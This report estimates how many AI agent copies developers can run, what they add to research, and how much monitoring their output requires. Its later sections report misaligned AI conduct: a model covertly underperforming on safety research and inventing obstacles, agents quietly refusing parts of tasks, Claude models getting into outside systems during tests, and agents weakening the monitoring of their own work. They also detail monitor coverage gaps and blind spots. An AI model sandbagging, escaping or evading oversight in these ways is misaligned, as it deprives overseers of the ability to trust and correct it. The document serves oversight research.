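The brain-based figure is low because today's models use much less computation per thought than the brain is assumed to use, if a token is anything like a thought. A person who thinks 380 words a minute produces about 8 tokens a second. By the article's figures for GPT-5, generating tokens at that rate takes 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times less than the 10^15 assumed for the brain. Perhaps the brain's extra computation gives it abilities that models lack, or perhaps the estimate for the brain is wrong.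 Either way, the hardware needs of an actual model are a better basis for counting copies, because that is what the developer has to run.

#### Fewer copies at much higher speed

AI 2027 estimates that one developer could run a million copies, each thinking at 500 words a second, which the forecast calls 50 times human speed. Adjusted for thinking speed and nonstop hours, a million such copies would equal about 210 million full-time workers.

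Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast, based his estimate on chips' memory and bandwidth, as in the serving calculations for Kimi K2.6. He assumed a model of 10 trillion weights running on a specialised chip that the leading developer has designed for itself. Each chip would have 17.8 TB of memory. The weights take up 5 TB at half a byte each, and miscellaneous uses take another 1.8 TB, which leaves 11 TB for caches. With contexts of 20,000 tokens, that is enough for 440 copies. A thousand chips could then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

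At the other extreme, Dean spreads each set of weights over ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group of chips. The thousand chips then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Making each copy 30 times as fast reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440. The measurements with DeepSeek V4 Pro show the same steep drop in copies as speed rises, although Dean did not fully model the delays in moving data between chips.

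The forecast uses a point in between. Its detailed table lists 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027, rising to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter. The summary gives a million copies at 500 words (about 670 tokens) a second, which is about two and a half times the total output in the table's last quarter. Part of the difference may be because the table averages over the quarter and the summary describes its end. The table is the safer source because it shows the inputs.

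The forecast's estimate of cache memory is already out of date. It allots 11 terabytes to 440 copies, which is 25 GB per copy, or about 1.25 MB per token. Kimi K2.6 needs 35 KB per token, about a thirty-sixth of that. Developers have shrunk the cache faster than the forecast allowed for, so the same memory would hold more copies or give each one a much longer context.

### How the forecasts have fared

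Only the figures from AI 2027, Li and Bye, and Dario Amodei ("millions of instances" by about 2027) are predictions about hardware that can be checked later. Epoch AI's 7 million was an estimate of what OpenAI could do at the time, and devrandom estimated how many copies of a hypothetical AI existing hardware could run. Karnofsky's figure came from a thought experiment about a future system.

The hardware forecasts in AI 2027 have been fairly accurate so far. It forecast a worldwide stock of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a count from January 2026 that is about a sixth lower. For the leading developer, it forecast an average of 1 million H100e during 2025 and 4 million during 2026. OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million in 2025 and may reach 6 million by the end of 2026, which gives midpoints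 of about 1.1 million for 2025 and 3.9 million for 2026. The forecast growth rate of 3.4-fold a year was, if anything, a little low, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's actual growth at around fourfold.

Nobody can check the forecast number of copies yet, because that part of the forecast starts in 2027. Running that many copies would require better hardware than developers have had so far. Dean's "chip" would combine as much silicon as 60 H100s and have more memory and bandwidth than a whole GB200 rack. For the same amount of arithmetic, it would have more than twice the rack's bandwidth.

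On current chips, the forecast for early 2027 looks somewhat high. Six percent of OpenAI's chips is about 130,000 GB300-equivalents, which could run at most about 100,000 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at 200 tokens a second. The forecast is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. But the measurement behind the 100,000 figure used agents with much longer contexts than Dean assumed, so the gap is probably smaller than threefold. OpenAI's Ultrafast service can already run faster than the forecast's copies would.

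The figures for late 2027 depend on research progress as well as hardware. In the scenario, AI systems automate much of AI research, which lets the developer fit greater ability into a model of 2 trillion weights instead of 10 trillion. The smaller model allows the number of copies and their speed to rise together. The compute forecast supplements the scenario *AI 2027*, to which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. If the research progress comes later, the million fast copies will also come later, even if the chips arrive on time.

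Amodei's condition was that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5 held between a tenth and a quarter of the company's chips at the time. The same fraction of its chips at the end of 2026 could run about 640,000 to 1.6 million agents at Kimi K3's measured rate. Each agent would write about 63 tokens a second, which is between seven and eight times the speed of human thought. On hardware alone, a frontier developer is close to the slow end of Amodei's description but far from running millions of copies at 100 times human speed, which would take more than 800 tokens a second per copy.

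Li and Bye's totals run through 2027, so the totals rest partly on memory that manufacturers have not yet shipped. Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centres could postpone the chips' use. Such delays matter less for a single developer than for the world, because the companies with the most money and the longest contracts are likely to get working chips first.

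## How many agents developers run on their own research, and what more copies add

If OpenAI's research organization has about 2,000 members, its researchers kept roughly 4,000 agents running on average in October 2026. By the end of the year, a tenth of the company's chips could run at least 200,000 agents. Measured by what a customer would have paid for the same work, though, the researchers' agents used perhaps 1 to 3% of the company's capacity. It's much less clear how much running more copies would speed up the research.

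### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI published two reports on how its research organization uses agents, in September and November 2026. The best-known figure, from the September report, is that by mid-August the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The figures count everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and cover most agent use but not all of it.

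| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays for each researcher's workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at API prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at API prices | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The October figures are from OpenAI's November report, *The jagged frontier*. The running time is from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the dollar values are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The dollar values are based on API prices, which outside software developers pay per token, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

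An average of 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, which one agent could work by running day and night. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, suggests that longer hours may account for most of this figure, because the machine works 24 hours while the human works eight. But four agents running for six hours each would give nearly the same total, and by October more than two thirds of the researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. These peaks include subagents, so a researcher who starts one agent that launches three more has reached four without personally supervising four pieces of work.

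Spending has grown faster than running time. The median researcher's use was close to zero in February and about $50 a day in April, according to the chart Willison described. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted growth curves whose slope could change at certain dates and found that the value of researchers' use had recently been doubling about monthly. From September to October, it rose 105% at the 90th percentile, which kept up the earlier pace, but 62% at the median, which means doubling in about six weeks.

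Between August and October, the median quadrupled but running time per researcher less than doubled, so an hour of agent work had evidently become more expensive. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI named several possible causes besides more activity, including a shift to costlier models and changes in how the models behave.

### How often the agents succeed

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier look for tasks with a known outcome and estimate how long each would have taken a person. Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes probably helps accuracy, but it may also exclude vaguer research, where success is hard to define.

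The November report uses an updated method to compare March with October. In October, agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models.

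Better models could explain the rise, but so could researchers who had learned which tasks to hand over. OpenAI acknowledges this.

In September the company also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is an important qualification, because in the six months before that report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

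### From hours and dollars to running agents

Converting these figures into a number of copies requires knowing how many people work in OpenAI's research organization. The figure of 2,000 used here is a guess, and the resulting number of copies scales in proportion to it.

At 5.7 agent-workdays each, 2,000 researchers get about 91,000 hours of agent work a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is 3,800 agents running at any moment. If all of it fell within the same eight-hour workday, 11,400 agents would run at once.

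The dollar figures imply much heavier use of the hardware. They include only a median and a 90th percentile, but these are enough to calculate a minimum for the mean. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another four tenths used at least $2,400, so the mean was at least $3,260 a day. If use follows a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that fits many kinds of spending, the mean was about $11,400.

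Peter Steinberger's Codex agents would have cost around $5 an hour each at standard speed. The next table shows how many agents at that rate would have cost as much as the researchers' use. Its last column compares each number with the 6.3 million frontier-model agents that all of OpenAI's chips could run at the end of 2026, at three agents per chip.

| Basis, October 2026 | Agents running on average | Share of OpenAI's capacity |
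|---|---|---|
| Reported running time | 3,800 | 0.06% |
| Value of use, lowest possible average | 54,000 | 0.9% |
| Value of use, log-normal average | 190,000 | 3% |

At one agent per chip, the shares would be three times as large.

The methods' results differ by a factor of 14 to 50. An hour of a researcher's agent was worth $71 to $250, while an hour of Steinberger's agents cost about $18 even in fast mode. OpenAI's researchers probably use a newer model with a higher price per token, and some may use faster modes. The running time may also leave out subagents. The hours are the better guide to how many sessions a person started, and the dollars are the better guide to how much hardware those sessions occupied, although the dollars overstate the hardware if OpenAI takes a larger profit on its newest model.

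On any of these figures, the research organization's agents used less than a tenth of what the company could run. If their use kept doubling every month from a starting point of 1 to 3%, they would fill all of OpenAI's end-of-year capacity within five to seven months. Unless the growth slows, the agents will start to displace customers and experiments.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known group of agents that a developer has run internally worked on mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

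If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked a combined 880,000 hours. A person working full time would need about 440 years to do the same. The whole research organization would use that much agent time in nearly ten days, assuming 2,000 researchers at October's rate. At three agents per chip, the run needed only about 3,300 chips, or 46 racks. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2026 could support more than 600 runs of that size at once.

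So something other than hardware keeps developers from routinely putting 10,000 agents on a problem. Mathematics suits large groups of agents unusually well because it needs no experiments, and because a program can check a formal proof, so nobody has to read the failed attempts.

The source of the central idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the run is better evidence that thousands of copies can carry out a promising approach than that they can find one. The run also does not show whether OpenAI needed so many copies, since a thousand might have found the proof in a few weeks, or in the same 88 hours.

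### What other developers report

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The measure doesn't show how many agents were running, because a task could be led by one agent or by fifty.

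Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites public benchmarks, including one that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. Scores on that benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But Anthropic points out that such tests can't show how much AI speeds up development inside a company.

Google DeepMind seems to have published no comparable figures, although it had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025.

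### Why more copies might speed up research

In an assessment published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. As The Rundown AI notes, the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

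Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer.

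Neither result is specifically about the number of copies. The simplest reason to expect more copies to help is that they can make more attempts. If each copy has a chance *p* of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, then with *n* copies

**chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

At OpenAI's 35% success rate for tasks of four to eight hours, three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 73%. If each copy had a 1% chance of solving a harder problem, 100 copies would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once, and 500 would almost certainly succeed. A developer with capacity for a million agents could make a great many attempts.

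The formula overstates the benefit of running more copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. It also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a formal proof but hard for a research plan.

Copies can also take on different jobs, some of which save computing power. An agent that notices a fault an hour into a training run may save days of work by thousands of chips. OpenAI's agents did best at watching for such faults, and putting an agent on every run would take little computing power.

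How much all this speeds up overall progress is more contentious, and people can disagree widely about it even if they agree on how much agents help each employee. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain the company had observed, which would be fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. The post's own guess is that about fivefold would be enough, if "productivity" means that every worker thinks and acts that much faster. On its reading, the AI Futures Project's model implies around eightfold.

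But even the fivefold figure is for faster workers. Running five times as many copies helps less than making each copy five times as fast whenever one task has to wait for another.

### Experiments

OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on work that agents can't yet do, and expects that work to become the main limit on progress. It says computing power may also become a more important limit as others weaken.

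For example, suppose each of 10,000 agents thinks of an experiment that needs 64 chips. Running all the experiments at once would take 640,000 chips, almost a third of what OpenAI will likely have at the end of 2026, while the agents themselves would need only a few thousand. Past some point, an extra copy only adds to the experiments waiting for chips. Someone also has to decide which experiments run first.

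In August, active experimenters at OpenAI ran more experiments on average than at any time since the company began keeping track in January 2025, even though it had just restricted some of its research for security reasons. The average rose along with the use of Codex. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones uses an economic model to show that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks limit overall progress. More copies mainly raise AI's productivity at the tasks it performs. If the remaining tasks are a strict bottleneck, the gain soon levels off.

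Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to code at Anthropic in a post that other METR staff disagree with. A commenter worked through the extreme case, in which coding becomes instant. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code needs the same amount of that work, they could produce only twice as much useful code as before. A company that reports a much larger increase must either have sped up the other work too or be writing a lot of code that adds little.

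The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Anthropic's figures. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, at 1.9 times. Claude's share may have grown between August and October, and Claude presumably also helps with tasks that people lead. METR's estimate may also include gains that had little to do with AI assistance.

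### Coordination

In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that research progress is limited by the ability to use many researchers at once, not just by how many there are. In the usual economic model of innovation, ideas get harder to find, and society keeps up by putting more effort into finding them. Automated research would supply enormous amounts of effort, so many people expect progress to explode. Trammell objects that a lab with millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. He calls the techniques for doing this parallelization technology, and they may improve more slowly than the supply of researchers grows.

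Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Trammell's argument is mostly about timing, and it weakens forecasts that multiply today's progress by the number of copies.

Economists often represent the problem with an exponent:

**rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^*λ***

If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, and going from 4,000 agents to a million would speed up their part of the work about 16-fold instead of 250-fold. Nobody has a good estimate of *λ* for AI agents. It could be lower than for people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, or higher, because agents can read everything their colleagues have written and don't need meetings.

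The more copies get in each other's way, and so the lower the exponent *λ*, the more a developer gains from running fewer, faster agents on the same chips. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro measurements, agents that generated text 2.6 times as fast each took up at least four times as much hardware. With *λ* at 0.5, running a quarter as many agents would only halve the rate of progress, and the 2.6-fold speedup could more than make up for that if the agents spend little time waiting for tools. A developer might therefore never want to run as many agents as its hardware could hold.

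An error in one piece of research can undermine other work that depends on it. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. It also revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge in AI research could bring a similar burden of checking. In a field without formal proofs, hundreds of agents might build on such an error for weeks.

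### Judgement

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and choose which results to pursue. To see what agents do, OpenAI sorted the tokens they produced by type of work. Every category had grown since January, and help with technical problems and the monitoring of runs had grown notably, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. (This understates planning somewhat, since a decision takes fewer words to write down than a program does.)

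Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in November when it tried six recent models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious problem for a developer that wants to run a hundred copies and have another copy pick the best answer.

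*Does AI speed up research?* describes a model of research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, in which agents resemble robots that pick apples. The robots collect every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had overlooked, but can't reach any higher. The harvest is large at first, but returns then fall sharply, and more robots of the same height would add almost nothing. The apples out of reach correspond to problems for which *p* is zero in the formula for repeated attempts.

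A better model can produce better ideas, however, and this may be happening quickly. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the people it interviewed credited them to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, interviewees said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

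### What an extra agent is worth

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff on how much they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% when the question was about their team's headcount and 30% when it was about the team's computing power, EconoTimes reports.

Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Each person was getting 5.7 agent-workdays per workday, so each agent-workday was worth about an eighth of a human workday, and an agent running around the clock, all week, was worth about half a full-time researcher. Estimates based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 workers per instance, so the survey result is near the low end.

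This calculation depends heavily on a hypothetical question. METR (2026) considered an earlier staff survey in an Anthropic risk report weak evidence, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing, and cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The result is also an average over all the agents in use. If researchers give agents the most suitable tasks first, the next agent adds less than the average one.

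The larger difficulty is that during 2026 developers gained better models, more agents and more chips while their staff got better at using them, and company-wide trends can't separate these causes. METR has piloted a randomised trial that can, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

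Everyone in the trial had the same task, so the choice of what to delegate can't explain the difference. But METR varied the model but not the number of copies. A developer could test the effect of more copies fairly easily by limiting some researchers to two agents and others to twenty, with the same model and the same budget for experiments, and comparing their results after a few weeks.

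## How much agent activity people and automated monitors would have to review

A developer that ran 100,000 agents at once could need more than a million people to read everything they wrote. Automated monitors could read the same text using a few percent of the agents' computing power, so hardware limits oversight less than the difficulty of picking ten bad sessions out of a million. Noticing an agent that quietly does its work badly is harder still.

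### Reading everything

A hundred thousand agents is less than half the low estimate for a frontier model on a tenth of OpenAI's chips. Suppose each one writes 20 tokens a second without pause:

**100,000 agents × 20 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds = about 173 billion tokens a day**

A person who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 115,000 words, or 154,000 tokens. Reading everything would take about 1.1 million people, or 11 for every agent, working seven days a week.

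Real agents pause, and in vLLM's AgentX run with DeepSeek V4 Pro they averaged about 12 tokens a second, including the time they spent waiting. An agent that mostly waits for experiments might write only a tenth of the time, so if it writes at 20 tokens a second, it would average 2 tokens a second overall.

| What people read (100,000 agents) | Tokens a day | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at 20 tokens a second without pause | 173 billion | 1.1 million |
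| Everything, at an average of 12 | 104 billion | 680,000 |
| Everything, at an average of 2 | 17 billion | 110,000 |
| Final code changes only, at ordinary reading speed | 2.4 billion | 16,000 |
| Final code changes only, at 20 minutes each | 2.4 billion | 100,000 |

The last two rows are based on each agent finishing one 100-line code change an hour, at about ten tokens a line. That makes 2.4 million changes a day. Each would take three minutes to read at ordinary speed, but nobody can check code properly that fast. At 20 minutes a change, reviewing only the finished code takes nearly as many people as reading everything written by agents that spend a tenth of their time writing.

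Finished code also doesn't show what an agent did while writing it. An agent could open files it had no reason to open, or change something on an outside website, and still submit code with no problems.

Agents already produce too much output for people to read all of it. OpenAI's research organization ran an estimated average of 3,800 agents at once in October 2026. Reading all their output would take about 4,300 full-time readers if each agent produced 2 tokens a second, and about 26,000 if each produced 12.

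### What a monitor reads, and when

A monitor typically reads a session's transcript, which contains the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the results. The monitor also needs information about what the agent had permission to do, since deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise and let it read the model's thinking, actions and network activity.

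Monitoring gives the most protection when it checks actions before they happen. After Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to watch its test environments. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Checking an agent's actions before they run slows the agent down. A typical turn in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark takes 8.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second, so a one-second check makes the turn about 12% longer. At 180 tokens a second, the turn takes 1.8 seconds, and the same check makes it more than 50% longer. A developer that pays for fast agents therefore has a strong incentive to let them act first and check their actions afterwards.

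Checking an agent's actions soon after it takes them can stop a run that has gone wrong, but only if somebody responds. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A faster human response would therefore have saved much more time than a faster monitor. In the AgentX benchmark, an agent sends a request about every 36 seconds. At that pace, an agent would send about 25 requests in the first 15 minutes and about 250 more in the 2.5 hours.

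Some monitoring happens hours or months after the agents act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls this asynchronous monitoring, and treats it separately from measures that block actions, such as sandboxes (isolated computing environments), classifiers and reviews of code changes. Asynchronous monitoring doesn't slow the agents down, and a developer can run it at night on chips that customers leave idle. It may detect a harmful action too late to prevent the harm, but it can help the developer prevent a repeat.

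### What monitoring costs

A model can read tokens much faster than it can write them, because prefill processes thousands of tokens each time the hardware loads the weights. One GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 can serve 800 agents with 128,000 tokens of context each, and each agent writes 35 tokens a second, for a total of 28,000. If the same rack only read, in chunks of 8,000 tokens, it could process about 5 million tokens a second at the 65% of rated arithmetic speed that Epoch AI estimates. Reading a token therefore takes less than a hundredth of the rack time that writing one does.

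A monitor has to read more than the agent wrote, because the transcript also contains files and command results. If it reads three tokens for every token the agent writes, reading takes 1.6% of a rack for each rack of agents. If it also writes a 300-token assessment of each 8,000-token piece of the transcript, that takes another 0.7%.

Measurements suggest a slightly higher figure. In vLLM's run, each GB300 produced about 260 tokens a second of agent output, so a monitor would have to read about 780 tokens a second. In LMSYS's test, each H100 read about 6,500 tokens a second while running an older DeepSeek model. A monitor using that model would need 12% of an H100 for each GB300 running agents, equivalent to about 5% of a GB300.

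On these assumptions, having a capable model read all of the agents' activity once takes 2 to 5% as much computing power as the agents themselves use. For agents running on 210,000 chips, that is roughly 5,000 to 10,000 additional chips. A smaller monitor would need less computing power, and several monitors per session would need more. OpenAI runs several on each session, including older models.

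Carelessly designed monitoring could use far more computing power than the agents themselves. If a monitor reread the whole 128,000-token session before every action, each reading would occupy a rack for about a tenth of a second. If the 800 agents spent all their time writing, at 444 tokens per action, they would attempt about 63 actions a second, and monitoring them would take more than six racks. A monitor that keeps its own KV cache needs to read only the new text, which avoids nearly all of this computation, but every session then has two caches in memory.

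### A thousand alerts and nine bad sessions

Even if a developer can read everything its agents do, most of what a good monitor flags may be harmless. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a day, and ten of them are bad. If a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones, it raises about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real.

The general formula is

**share of alerts that are real = *b* × *c* ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)**

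where *b* is the share of sessions that are bad, *c* is the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches and *f* is the share of good sessions it wrongly flags. In the example, *b* is one in 100,000, and just 0.9% of alerts are real. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one real alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten would leave about 109 alerts, still with nine real ones among them.

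Wu and colleagues recorded an average of 32,700 tokens per coding session, which a person would need about 1.7 hours to read in full. The next table uses that time to compare several ways of choosing what people read.

| Arrangement | Sessions people read each day | Bad ones among them | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% sample, no monitor | 10,000 | 0.1 | 2,100 |
| One monitor | 1,009 | 9 | 215 |
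| Two independent monitors, where either can raise an alert | 2,010 | 9.9 | 430 |
| Second monitor checks alerts and clears 99% of false ones | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Second monitor checks alerts but clears only half of false ones | 508 | 8 | 110 |

Sampling is impractical for finding something this rare, because 2,000 people would find only one bad session every ten days. A sample with no bad sessions also gives little reassurance. If people read 1,000 random sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% are bad, which could still mean 3,000 bad sessions a day. Sampling does work well for common faults, and it needs no monitor. If 1% of sessions contain a certain kind of mistake, a sample of 500 will almost certainly include at least one.

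A second monitor that checks the first one's alerts can greatly reduce the number of false alarms people have to read. It costs almost nothing because it reads a thousand sessions instead of a million, so a developer can afford to use its best model, with the full transcript and plenty of time to think. But if both monitors find the same harmless sessions suspicious for the same reasons, people still have hundreds of false alarms to read, as the table's last two rows show. The second monitor also can't catch the session that the first one missed, because it only checks alerts.

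Escalation also saves time if reviewers start with the suspicious passage and read the rest only when they need to. At 15 minutes an alert, 32 people could review the single monitor's 1,009 alerts, instead of 215.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and misused that access. A scan for signs such as web addresses picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. If those 9.2 million were as long as typical coding sessions, one person would have needed nearly 8,000 working years to read them.

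The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as bad. That is encouraging but not a strong test, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four because it didn't include the relevant transcripts for the other. Anthropic discovered that incident, which dated from January 2026, in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

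### Coverage and alerts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Sessions that never reach a monitor are a problem for ordinary internal use too. On October 22, METR published the results of a pilot exercise that tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR estimated that the monitoring system could check only about 75 to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

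According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic monitored about half of the tokens from agents' scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop. At the end of August, the company announced that it had expanded its asynchronous monitoring to most other internal agent use, so its coverage has probably risen since.

If bad sessions are spread evenly, the share of them that a monitor catches is its catch rate on the sessions it reads multiplied by its coverage. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions it reads would catch 85% of all bad sessions at 94% coverage, 68% at 75% and 45% at 50%. But bad sessions may well be spread unevenly. Experimental tools and hastily built scaffolds are more likely than standard ones to lack monitoring, and perhaps also to give agents unusual access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz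 lists an instance of agents at Anthropic that had access to sensitive resources but no monitoring or restrictions.

Only a small number of alerts reach people. The technology news site SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Many of the 1,000 came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke misbehaviour. At Anthropic, a second stage filters out false positives, leaving about 50 sessions a week for people to review.

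So both companies were sending about 50 sessions a week to human reviewers, and two people working full time could have read them all in full. At OpenAI, that works out to between one session in 10,000 and one in 100,000, a rate 10 to 100 times lower than in the worked example.

A rate that low could mean that the monitors are very accurate and agents rarely misbehave, or that the companies set the threshold high and missed a lot of misbehavior. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and some that they hadn't, but employees report only what they notice. A hundred reviewers could read about 2,300 sessions a week in full. For a company with billions in revenue, that would be a cheap way to look for misbehavior below the threshold.

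METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is less reassuring than the alert counts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

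METR's review was fairly quick and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that the public version left out. METR concluded from these examples that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed.

If METR is right about why the risk is low, the margin of safety will shrink as models improve, unless monitoring improves too. Agents have occasionally weakened the monitoring of their own work, which supports Rein's argument that developers should treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as security-critical.

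### Work that is quietly bad

Most monitors look for an action that an agent shouldn't have taken. An agent that does a poor job may never take one. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes this problem in GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capability tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

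OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, which isn't very surprising, because agents often fail at hard tasks and a transcript of a deliberate failure can look much like that of an honest one. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company couldn't find the exact cause.

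People can also miss open refusals. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), agents at Anthropic refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

Comparing many results can reveal patterns that no single transcript shows. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 16% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 490 graded items in each group, or more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A company with thousands of agents could collect that many quickly. It would have more difficulty finding a reliable way to grade the tasks and finding pairs of tasks that differ only in their purpose, which are rare in real safety research.

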